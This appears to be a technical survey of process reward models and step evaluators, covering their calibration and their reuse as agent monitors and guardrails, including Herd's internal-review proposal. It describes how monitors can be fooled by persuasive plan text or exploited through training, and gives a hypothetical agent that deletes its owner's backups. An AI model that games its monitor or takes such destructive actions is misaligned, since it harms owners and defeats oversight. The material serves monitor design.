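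These labels mix validity with progress. Restating a problem would be neutral, and a poor but technically valid suggestion might be too. Users of the model can count neutral steps as good, which makes the score closer to a measure of validity, or as bad, which makes it depend more on progress. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting them as good and multiplying the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct.

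For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which saved effort but left little information about what happens after a mistake. The team also deliberately chose convincing wrong solutions, which their current model rated highly despite an incorrect final answer. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly. Choosing solutions this way is good for finding errors that fool the evaluator, but a monitor's designer shouldn't assume that the scores are calibrated for an ordinary mix of runs.

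Ratings collected under other instructions measure different things. *AutoPRM* (2024) asked annotators to find the first "significant error", as Uesato and colleagues defined it in 2022. A step has such an error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising that step. This definition combines validity with viability, so 4 + 9 = 13 would count as an error even though the arithmetic is right.

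Software can label steps for validity alone when it can express them formally. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic solution into a separate inference and checks it with Z3, an automated reasoning program. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels for written proofs on Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Formal checking is especially useful for proofs because they often have no short final answer to compare with an answer key.

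A model can also output several quantities separately. The evaluator in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) first predicts whether a step contains either of two types of error, one of which is inconsistency with the question or earlier steps. It then uses those predictions to estimate how good the step is. Separate outputs suit monitoring because an operator can respond differently to a faulty step than to one that is merely unhelpful.

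### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an experiment on each step. A second model, the *completer*, continues the solution from that step $N$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. If $c$ of the $N$ continuations are correct, there are two natural labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

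The soft label estimates success probability under the completer. The hard label is meant to detect viability, but it can miss a solution that the completer rarely finds. If each of the $N$ continuations succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of a positive hard label is $1-(1-q)^N$. With the eight continuations that Wang and colleagues used to build their training data, a state with $q = 0.05$ would get a positive label only 34% of the time. With the random player as completer, the state 4, 4 and 10 would get one only 14% of the time, even though it is solvable.

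Sampling more continuations reduces this problem but makes it more likely that a bad step will be labeled good, because a continuation can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and one such continuation is enough to give the step a positive hard label. To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with theirs 86% of the time at $N=4$, but agreement fell as $N$ grew further, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The team still trained on hard labels, because they were easier to fit into a standard training setup and produced evaluators that performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

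The labels also depend on the completer's ability. Larger completers gave better labels, and one that wasn't trained on the test questions gave noticeably worse ones. A monitor trained on these labels learns to predict how well the completer would do from each state, which may differ from how well the monitored model would do.

Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error. The search starts by sampling continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, it moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first. A 16-step solution needs about four such tests instead of 16. The method relies on a run being unable to regain viability once it is lost. However, when the completer can correct earlier mistakes, the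 search finds where the completer stops recovering, which may be well after the first invalid step.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) draws the same distinction in general terms. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a *value model* predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. Training a process reward model on sampled continuations also teaches it to predict eventual success. The designer of a monitor may want exactly that, as long as no one reads a low score as proof of a mistake.

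The evaluators in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) predict $A_\mu$, the change in success probability that a step produces for a *prover* $\mu$, which may be a different model from the one being scored. If a capable prover is equally likely to succeed before and after the model restates the question, that step scores zero, whereas a rating of success probability alone would still be high. A prover that always fails or always succeeds, whatever steps came before, gives no useful differences.

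### Action values for agents

Checking an agent's steps one at a time is harder than checking arithmetic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often not clear-cut, so developers estimate it from eventual outcomes. For example, a search query can be valid and still lead to useless results.

A step rating usually estimates an *action value*, or Q-value, which is the final reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then continues as usual. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success after taking $a$.

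Zhai, Yang and colleagues trained such an evaluator on two tasks, including WebShop, a simulated online shop (*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*). In one case, a customer wanted black anti-slip women's sandals for under $50. An agent prioritised "black" and the price, opened a product that wasn't for women, and failed to get back to the search page. The better choice was to prioritise "women", "anti-slip" and the price, and select the colour later.

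To collect training data, the agent explored a tree of possible actions. The program repeatedly followed a promising branch, sampled new actions at its end, and let the agent continue until the task finished or it ran out of steps. Finished tasks earned a reward from 0 to 1, while runs that hit the limit received a fixed negative score. After each attempt, the program updated the average value of every state along the path. The estimated value of an action was then the average for the state it led to:

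$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}).$$

Zhai and colleagues expected these averages to separate good actions from bad ones, but not to be exact, because the search was limited. They therefore took the best path in each tree and paired each action on it with the lowest-valued alternative. They then trained a small language model to prefer the better action in each pair. On a new task, the agent proposes several actions and takes the one this model scores highest. This raised the WebShop performance of one small agent by 103%.

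The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two actions at the same point in a run, so the model learns which action is better but not whether either is good enough. A score of 0.2 might belong to the best action in one situation and to a bad one in another. A score threshold in a monitor would therefore need separate calibration against the outcomes of complete runs.

### Permanent errors and repairs

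Process reward models also differ in what they assume happens after a mistake. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, treat it as permanent. Their conditional reward model looks for the first "wrong state", from which the run can no longer reach the correct answer. Its output $h(t)$ is the probability that the run enters a wrong state at step $t$, given that it has not done so already. The probability that the run is still sound after step $t$ is then

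$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-h(k)),$$

and the reward for a step is the change in its logarithm:

$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log(1-h(t)).$$

If $h$ is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60 over three steps, $S$ goes from 0.99 to 0.97 to 0.39, and no later step can raise it. Training raises the final value of $S$ on correct runs and lowers it on wrong runs, which also teach the model where the first wrong state occurred.

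In the middle of a run, $S(t)$ is only the probability that nothing has gone wrong so far, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. The two are equal only at the last step. A model that solves 30% of its problems could have $S = 0.99$ after an easy first step. A monitor that applies one threshold to many tasks needs comparable scores, and $S$ has the same meaning for every question. When the team pooled answers to different questions and ranked them by score, correct answers were more concentrated near the top than with the other reward models they tested.

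Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also treat errors as permanent, but their evaluator learns only from whether final answers are correct. They object that labels from sampled continuations reflect what might happen after a step rather than whether the step is right. In their scheme, a partial solution is faulty if it contains any error, and a whole run is faulty if any of its partial solutions is. The model gives each partial solution an error probability $p_t$, and training compares a weighted average of these with the final outcome:

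$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Steps with higher error probabilities count for more, and a smaller $\alpha$ strengthens this effect.

When Jia and colleagues instead used the highest $p_t$ alone, the model learned to output almost zero until the final step, then raise its output sharply if the answer was wrong. It could classify outcomes, but as a monitor it would have given no early warning.

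The weighted version worked better. One example task was to find distinct positive integers with a product of 84 and the smallest possible sum. The solution wrongly used 2 twice in its third step. The error probabilities for its four steps were 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94.

Both designs struggle with models that correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore also labels the steps after a mistake. A step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Jia and colleagues instead suggest deleting whatever the model has retracted and scoring only the argument that remains. They trained their evaluator on solutions without self-corrections.

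Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repair into the mathematics. For each step, their model predicts a *break* probability $b_t$, the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a *repair* probability $r_t$, the chance that it fixes faulty reasoning. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

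$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,r_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

When $r_t = 0$ for every $t$, this has the same form as the product for $S(t)$. The table below applies both versions to the slip in the puzzle, using invented break and repair probabilities.

| Step | $b_t$ | $r_t$ | $g_t$ with repair | $g_t$ without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Wait, 13 − 9 = 4" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
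| 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 6 × 4 = 24 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The version with repair ends with the right verdict, but a monitor that raises an alarm when the score first falls below 0.5 would raise it at the first step in both versions. To benefit from repair, the monitor has to wait a little before raising an alarm or be able to cancel one.

When Gan and colleagues switched repair off, results fell on all four of their tests. The largest drop was in a search over partial solutions, where accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. The score for locating first errors fell by 1.3 points. They also measured how strongly each estimate depends on the previous one, which is given by $1-b_t-r_t$. The median was 0.092, so a typical step almost resets the estimate. The model receives the full text each time and can presumably detect errors and corrections there directly, which leaves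 less for the formula to carry forward.

### Matching the rating to the purpose

| Purpose of the monitor | Quantity to rate |
|---|---|
| Check whether the reasoning deserves trust | Validity |
| Abandon runs that cannot succeed | Viability |
| Decide when to call in a stronger model or a person | Success probability |
| Notice loops and wasted effort | Progress |
| Block dangerous or unauthorised actions | Harm |

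A validity rating is a poor predictor of whether a run will fail. A correct step such as 4 + 9 = 13 passes even if the run can no longer succeed after it, while 13 − 9 = 5 triggers an alarm even when the model is about to correct it. But an uncorrected invalid step matters to someone who plans to publish a proof or reuse an intermediate result, regardless of the final answer.

Success probability has the opposite weakness, because a low rating can mean either a bad step or a hard problem. Mistral-7B had a success rate of 0.26 in the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, so perfect estimates made before it wrote anything would average 0.26. An alarm triggered by ratings below 0.5 would go off in many runs that contained no mistake yet. The rating would also stay high when faulty reasoning was leading to the right answer.

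If viability is truly zero, stopping the run loses nothing except the chance to learn from it. A viable state may still be unpromising, however, since the random player has only a 2% chance at 4, 4 and 10. Conversely, hard labels from sampled continuations can make a difficult but solvable state look hopeless if the completer is weak.

A progress monitor can underrate useful caution, because checking a calculation that turns out to be right may barely change the success probability, just as restating the question does. It can also miss a gradual decline. If the success probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 in ten steps of 0.05, a monitor that flags only single drops of 0.10 or more will not flag any of them. Tracking the probability itself as well as its changes avoids this problem.

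None of these four ratings is a safe basis for a guardrail. Deleting the backups would get a high success rating, while a guardrail using that rating might block a harmless search because it was unlikely to help. Zhai and colleagues' action values have this limitation because their only reward is how well the task turned out. Automatic checks of a tool call's format would also let the deletion through if the folder name was correct. To catch the deletion, the evaluator needs information about what the owner has permitted and what the action would destroy, which is why guardrail developers collect separate labels for harm.

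## What changes when ratings are used to monitor instead of search

Even an evaluator that estimates the right quantity can work much better in a search than in a monitor. A search compares candidates with each other and can return to the ones it passed over, while a monitor compares a single rating with a fixed standard.

### Order and level

Suppose an evaluator rates three candidate steps 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a monitor raises an alarm at any rating below 0.35, so none of the three would trigger it. If the evaluator rated every step 0.3 lower, the ratings would be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A search would still pick the same candidate, but the monitor would raise an alarm whichever step the model took.

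Ratings of success probability are *calibrated* if steps rated 0.8 lead to success 80% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that ranking doesn't require calibration, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. The paper lists safety monitoring among the uses that do require calibration.

If the shift is the same everywhere, the operator can correct for it by lowering the threshold to 0.05. Correcting for it is harder when the shift differs between tasks. Suppose the evaluator rates geometry steps 0.3 too low but rates algebra steps correctly. A threshold of 0.35 would flag geometry steps that should be rated 0.6, while a threshold of 0.05 would pass algebra steps with only a 10% chance of success. A search is unaffected, because it only compares candidates for the same problem.

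Some evaluators have this weakness by design. Like the action values that Zhai and colleagues trained, many reward models learn only from comparisons, in this case between responses to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers often use for this, the probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r_a$ and $r_b$:

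$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

Adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that such scores are meaningful only within one prompt.

A monitor needs ratings that distinguish good runs from bad ones, on a scale that means the same thing from task to task. Calibrated ratings can still fail to distinguish them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. If 70% of runs succeed and the evaluator rates every run 0.7, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate the good runs from the bad ones.

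### Calibration of process reward models

To measure calibration, Park and colleagues took language models' solutions to mathematics problems and cut them off at various points. They estimated each partial solution's probability of success by having the model that wrote it generate continuations. They then compared this estimate with the score from a process reward model, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had performed best among small open models on an earlier test.

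Their main measure, *expected calibration error*, groups similar ratings, takes the gap between the average rating and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table shows results for four of the six models, before and after a repair described below. The MATH500 problems resemble those the evaluator was trained on, while the AIME problems come from a harder competition.

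| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the original ratings were off by about 50 percentage points on average, and almost all of the error was overestimation. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 could fail to flag many runs that had little chance of success.

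The evaluator's rating doesn't take into account which model will continue the work. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the MATH500 problems in a single attempt and Qwen-2.5-7B solved 80%, but the same first step would get the same rating whichever of them was solving the problem.

The lowest figure in the table, 0.004, is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems in one attempt, so an evaluator that rated everything close to zero would also be almost perfectly calibrated.

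A second experiment shows how differently the same evaluator can perform at ranking and at absolute judgement. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, that is 7 attempts when $p = 0.5$ and 44 when $p = 0.1$. Park and colleagues had the evaluator estimate $p$ from the question alone, before the model had written any steps, and used the formula to set the number of attempts, up to a limit of 64.

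When the original ratings set the number of attempts on MATH500, R1-Llama-8B averaged 1.04 attempts per question, so the evaluator must have rated nearly every question at 0.99 or higher. The model got 67.3% of the answers right, the same as with a single attempt. When it made all 64 attempts and the same evaluator ranked them, the top choice was right 82.4% of the time. With repaired estimates setting the number of attempts, accuracy was 80.4% with about 22 attempts per question. The evaluator therefore ranked answers well enough to add 15 percentage points, but its original absolute estimates didn't help decide how many attempts to make. Those estimates came from rating questions with no solution steps, which is an unusual job for a process reward model.

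### Repairing the scale

The standard corrections adjust every rating in the same way. Temperature scaling, for example, makes them all more or less extreme by the same factor. Park and colleagues found that such methods often helped with weak models, whose ratings were consistently too high, but typically failed on AIME.

Their repair replaces the last layer of the process reward model so that it predicts several percentiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. The correction can then depend on the type of question and the position of the step. The designer of a monitor could set its level of caution by choosing which percentile triggers an alarm. Raising an alarm when the 10th percentile is low would catch more failures, while waiting until the 90th percentile is low would cause fewer false alarms.

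Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, also found that process reward models tend to overestimate success. They noticed that when percentiles are predicted separately, the estimate for a higher percentile can fall below the one for a lower percentile. Their method prevents this by learning the whole curve of percentiles at once. It substantially improved calibration for evaluators whose rankings were already reliable, but a better scale can't make up for unreliable rankings.

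The same problem occurs in tasks with images. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a training method that penalises overestimation. The method had the lowest calibration error of those compared on four sets of such tasks. All three repairs use success rates from sampled continuations, so an operator who switches models has to recheck the monitor's calibration.

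### Calibration of stated ratings

Ratings that a model generates as text, like GPT-4's labels in Tree of Thoughts, also tend to be overconfident, although most measurements are of final answers instead of steps. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct, so a monitor based on these ratings would rarely raise an alarm.

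The probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens can be more informative than the confidence it states. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Stated confidence was worse calibrated for every model in the main comparison. Gemma-3-4B, which answered 16% of the questions correctly, had a calibration error of 0.78 for its stated confidence and 0.50 for its token probabilities, both too high to be a good basis for an alarm.

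Newer and larger models are better calibrated, but their calibration still varies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers that models gave with 90 to 100% stated confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence on these answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

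Poorly calibrated ratings can still contain useful information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.16 to 0.27. Fitting an order-preserving correction to a separate set of questions reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.032. For monitoring a stable set of tasks, a few hundred labelled runs may therefore be enough to calibrate the ratings. Park and colleagues' results on AIME suggest that the correction may not carry over to harder or unfamiliar tasks.

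Agents overestimate their own work too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which suggests that monitors should be prompted to look for faults instead of giving a general verdict.

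*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that acted in an environment and estimated their own progress. Each was overconfident on average about both its current progress and the final outcome. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success, and they lowered their forecasts only gradually as they worked. A monitor that relied on those forecasts would tend to raise alarms late.

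### Selection for overrated steps

A search that picks the candidate with the highest rating selects for evaluator error as well as for quality. Suppose five candidate steps are equally good, and each rating equals the true quality plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any one rating has an average error of zero, but the highest of the five overstates quality by about 1.16 on average. That figure is 0.56 with two candidates, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

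If the candidates are equally good, choosing the highest-rated one does no harm, but its rating is inflated. This matters if the system then uses the same rating to decide whether the step is safe to carry out. Rating the winner again would remove the random part of the error, but any systematic preference would remain because the evaluator would repeat it.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how much selection an evaluator can support. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is correct and has a true quality $\Delta$ above the others. All ratings have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-rated wrong candidate benefits from being the highest of $n-1$ draws, which adds roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ to its rating. This bonus is as large as the quality gap when the number of candidates reaches

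$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

$\hat{n}$ is between 2 and 3 if the quality gap equals one standard deviation of the error, about 8 if it equals two, and 91 if it equals three. A modest improvement in the evaluator therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues expect search to degrade performance beyond $\hat{n}$, but their assumptions don't quite imply this. They assume that the correct candidate has a higher average rating than the others and the same spread of errors, so picking the top-rated candidate always beats picking one at random. Search can do worse than no search only if the evaluator systematically favours wrong steps.

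In their experiments, search raised or lowered accuracy depending on the rating. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At the widest setting, the search kept four partial solutions and chose among 16 candidates at every step. When it rated candidates by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model's text is under that model, accuracy was flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the others. With a process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. If perplexity favors fluent text over correct text, that would explain the losses.

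A monitor that doesn't influence which steps the model takes has no tendency to see overrated ones. But its alarm depends on the lowest rating in the run, so it tends to react to underrated steps. If five steps are equally sound and their ratings have the same random errors as before, the lowest rating will be about 1.16 too low on average. The random errors that make a search overrate the option it selects therefore make a monitor raise false alarms in good runs.

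Training a model to earn high ratings from a monitor brings back the selection for overrated steps, because it strengthens any behaviour that gets a high rating, including behaviour the evaluator overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes this as a general weakness of learned rewards, which also pick up irrelevant features such as the length of a response. It adds that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of such exploitation and the cost. After such training, a high rating is weaker evidence of good work. Letting an agent retry until the monitor approves an action has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

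### Larger search budgets

If selection favours evaluator errors, more search should eventually stop helping. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with sampling many complete solutions. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was correct.

With one final solution, search guided by a process reward model did more than 20 percentage points better on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. By 16 solutions it was doing worse, and with 32 it was about 5 points behind. On the harder MATH problems, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32 solutions.

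One evaluator tested estimates the probability of eventual success. In 77 to 89% of the failed searches that used it, depending on the model and the problems, a viable partial solution was available at some step, but the evaluator ranked it too low to keep. The comparison somewhat favors plain sampling, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. But it shows how selecting by evaluator score can remove the variety that makes repeated attempts valuable.

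*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several kinds of tree search and scored them on a single final answer. None beat writing eight complete solutions and choosing the one with the highest final score, although the searches used much more compute. The process reward model poorly predicted whether a partial solution would succeed, and it became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

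*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how searches guided by a step evaluator fail. A search that keeps only one candidate fails at a step if the evaluator rates any hopeless candidate above every viable one. Joo and Klabjan argue that this becomes more likely as the search goes deeper. Their method keeps a varied set of highly rated candidates rather than only the top few, so that one kind of evaluator error is less likely to affect them all. It improved guided search by 17 to 35% on average without retraining the evaluator.

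Their analysis assumes that ratings are noisiest early in a solution, when the answer is still far away, whereas *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* measured lower reliability later. This disagreement affects whether an operator should be more sceptical of early or late alarms. Which alarms are less reliable may depend on the evaluator and on what its ratings estimate.

Accuracy can also decline for reasons other than the evaluator. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) studied a search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. With Llama2-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 56.0% with a small search budget, 56.7% with a medium one and 53.6% with a large one. The paper found that the search kept returning to a few options and neglected the rest.

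A new search rule kept the same evaluator but divided the search effort differently. It starts with several candidate steps, explores each equally, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. With this rule, accuracy rose with the budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% to 58.4%. On the Game of 24, the old search's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.9% between the medium and large budgets, while the new one's rose from 83.4% to 85.3%. A search that divides its effort better can therefore get more out of an imperfect evaluator, but a monitor can't use this method because it has no other candidates to explore.

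### Second chances

Suppose a task takes ten steps and an evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of sound steps, with independent errors. A search that has three sound candidates at each step, and needs only one of them to survive, has a $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, chance of losing all three at any given step. Over ten steps, the chance that this happens at least once is about 8%. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the same evaluator rejects a step would raise a false alarm in $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of sound runs.

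This advantage shrinks when the errors are related. If the evaluator rejects all three candidates because they use the same unfamiliar method, having three is no better than having one. In the crossword experiment, for example, the search pruned correct grids because GPT-4 didn't know some of the words.

Mistakenly approving a bad step can also be harder to correct in monitoring than in search. A search can backtrack from a hopeless path, but a monitor may be unable to stop a bad action after approving it.

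In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied tree search to agents that use tools. The agent tries several actions from the same point, observes what happens, and rates each result. It continues from the promising ones. When an attempt fails, it writes a short analysis to use in later attempts.

On WebShop, the simulated online shop, this raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 28% with ReAct to 38%. On 100 questions that required information from more than one Wikipedia page, it raised accuracy from 32% to 63%, although the agent was told whether each answer was correct and could try again. When Zhou and colleagues removed the language model's ratings from the search, accuracy on these questions fell to 37%.

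The method depends on being able to return to an earlier state. This is easy with pure text, because the program can give the model the text up to that point. The simulated shop can also be reset. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that not every environment allows this. Their search tried each shopping request up to 30 times, and an attempt could end with a purchase. In a real shop, the failed attempts could have placed many unwanted orders.

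In an agent search, the evaluator rates an action after receiving its result, which Zhou and colleagues say improves the rating. A guardrail has to rate the action before it is carried out, so it can't use evidence such as an error message or an unexpected page. An evaluator that looks accurate in an agent search may therefore do worse as a guardrail, even on the same actions.

### How accurate an evaluator has to be

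Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, cite another team's finding that tree search needs an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy to beat the simpler method of ranking complete answers. They add that most language models fell short of this, and that the finding came from tests with only one generator, CodeLlama-13B. The 90% figure is best treated as a rough guide, because the required accuracy also depends on how many good candidates the generator supplies and how many the search keeps.

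A step evaluator that is accurate enough for search could be far too inaccurate for a monitor, because wrongly flagged steps add up over a run. A monitor could reduce its false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence than a single bad rating, but it would then miss more failures or catch them later.

Chen and colleagues studied the generator and the evaluator separately. They used the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the player works out who is who from their statements. In both puzzles, a program can determine which steps can still lead to a solution.

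One study tested Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 27 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 70 billion as both generators and evaluators. To test them as generators, it paired them with an artificial evaluator that chose viable steps at a set rate, from 20% to 100%. To test them as evaluators, it paired them with an artificial generator that produced viable steps at a set rate, from 20% to 80%.

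Larger models were much better generators. In the Game of 24, the gap between the largest and smallest Llama models widened as the artificial evaluator became more accurate, because even a good evaluator can only choose from what the generator produces. As evaluators, the three models performed almost identically in that game and differed only slightly in the logic puzzle. This fits the original Tree of Thoughts experiment, in which weakening the generator reduced performance far more than weakening the evaluator.

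Search did not always help. With a strong generator, Tree of Thoughts solved 33.7% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 3.5% for the simpler methods. On Knights and Knaves, it often did worse than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and did better only with a very accurate evaluator. Chen and colleagues suggest that the logic puzzle has too few possible paths for search to help much.

These results give reason to doubt that a more capable model will automatically make a better monitor. But they measure evaluators by how often the whole search succeeds, which can hide differences that a direct test of the ratings would reveal. The evaluators were also prompted to judge, not trained to. The gains that Dalal and colleagues got from a trained process reward model suggest that the choice of evaluator can matter a great deal.

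It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for newer models. The study used models from 2024, before training on verifiable rewards taught many models to check their own reasoning. The 2026 results on stated confidence don't resolve this, because calibration is different from the ability to tell good steps from bad ones. A proper test would repeat the experiment with newer evaluators and the same generator.

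### Reusing a reviewer for safety

Despite these differences, there is a practical argument for using one reviewer for both purposes. Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed that an agent submit its plans to a fresh copy of a language model before acting. The copy hasn't seen the reasoning that led to the plan, so it is less likely to share any errors in that reasoning. It can be asked how the plan might fail and what its worst side effects could be. If the estimated harm passes a threshold, the agent drops the plan or asks a person.

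The argument is that developers already want a reviewer that catches plans that won't work, because it makes their agents more useful. Once that reviewer exists, adding questions about safety requires little sacrifice in performance, money or effort, which researchers call a low *alignment tax*. Herd cited Tree of Thoughts as an example of the kind of system he meant, since it already combines a model's judgements with an ordinary program.

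Herd returned to the idea in 2025, after developers had begun training models to reason at length. He suggested reviewing an agent's tool calls and any changes to its goals or memory before they take effect, and checking more important decisions more closely. He expected developers to build such reviews anyway, to stop agents from wasting money or embarrassing their owners.

He acknowledged that a plan could contain text that sways the reviewer, such as a claim that the plan is very safe and beneficial. He also acknowledged that developers would be under pressure to weaken a reviewer that used too many resources or rejected too many plans. He didn't consider internal review reliable enough on its own for an agent to run without supervision.

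Readers of the 2023 post raised further objections in the comments:

- One commenter argued that short prompts would produce poor judgements of complicated plans. The reviewer might need to read whole textbooks on the relevant subjects, which would make the alignment tax large after all, and less careful competitors would skip it.
- The same commenter expected capable models to have tendencies that they can't express in words. These would influence the plans, and a reviewer that works entirely through language would miss them.
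- Another concern was that safety ideas are cheap to suggest and expensive to run. Each one needs staff and computing power and slows the product down, and it is hard to predict which will work at scale.

Herd agreed that the approach was imperfect but replied that most of these problems would affect any system based on neural networks. He also emphasized making agents willing to accept correction, so that people could fix what the reviewer missed. A more enthusiastic commenter pointed out that developers can test the reviewer separately from the agent, as often as they like. This is useful for a monitor because developers can measure false alarms and missed detections before anyone relies on the system.

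Those tests are necessary because a reviewer's success at improving results is weak evidence of its value for safety. A reviewer that judged only effectiveness would approve the plan to free up disk space by deleting the owner's backups. Developers can reuse the software that pauses the agent and calls the reviewer, but they need to validate the safety judgement separately.

In the comments, one reader asked whether the reviewer's verdicts would be used to train the agent. Herd said they would only decide whether the agent acts, and he hoped developers would avoid continuous reinforcement learning in such systems. The reader was pessimistic, calling continuous reinforcement learning "a no-brainer from a capabilities standpoint". The reader also described an alternative in which developers finish training the agent and add the reviewer only after deployment. The agent would then never learn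 from the reviewer's verdicts, so training could not teach it to exploit the reviewer's mistakes.

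## How a series of ratings becomes an alarm

The more steps a monitor rates in a run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a good run of 30 steps has a 45% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.17%, or one step in 600.

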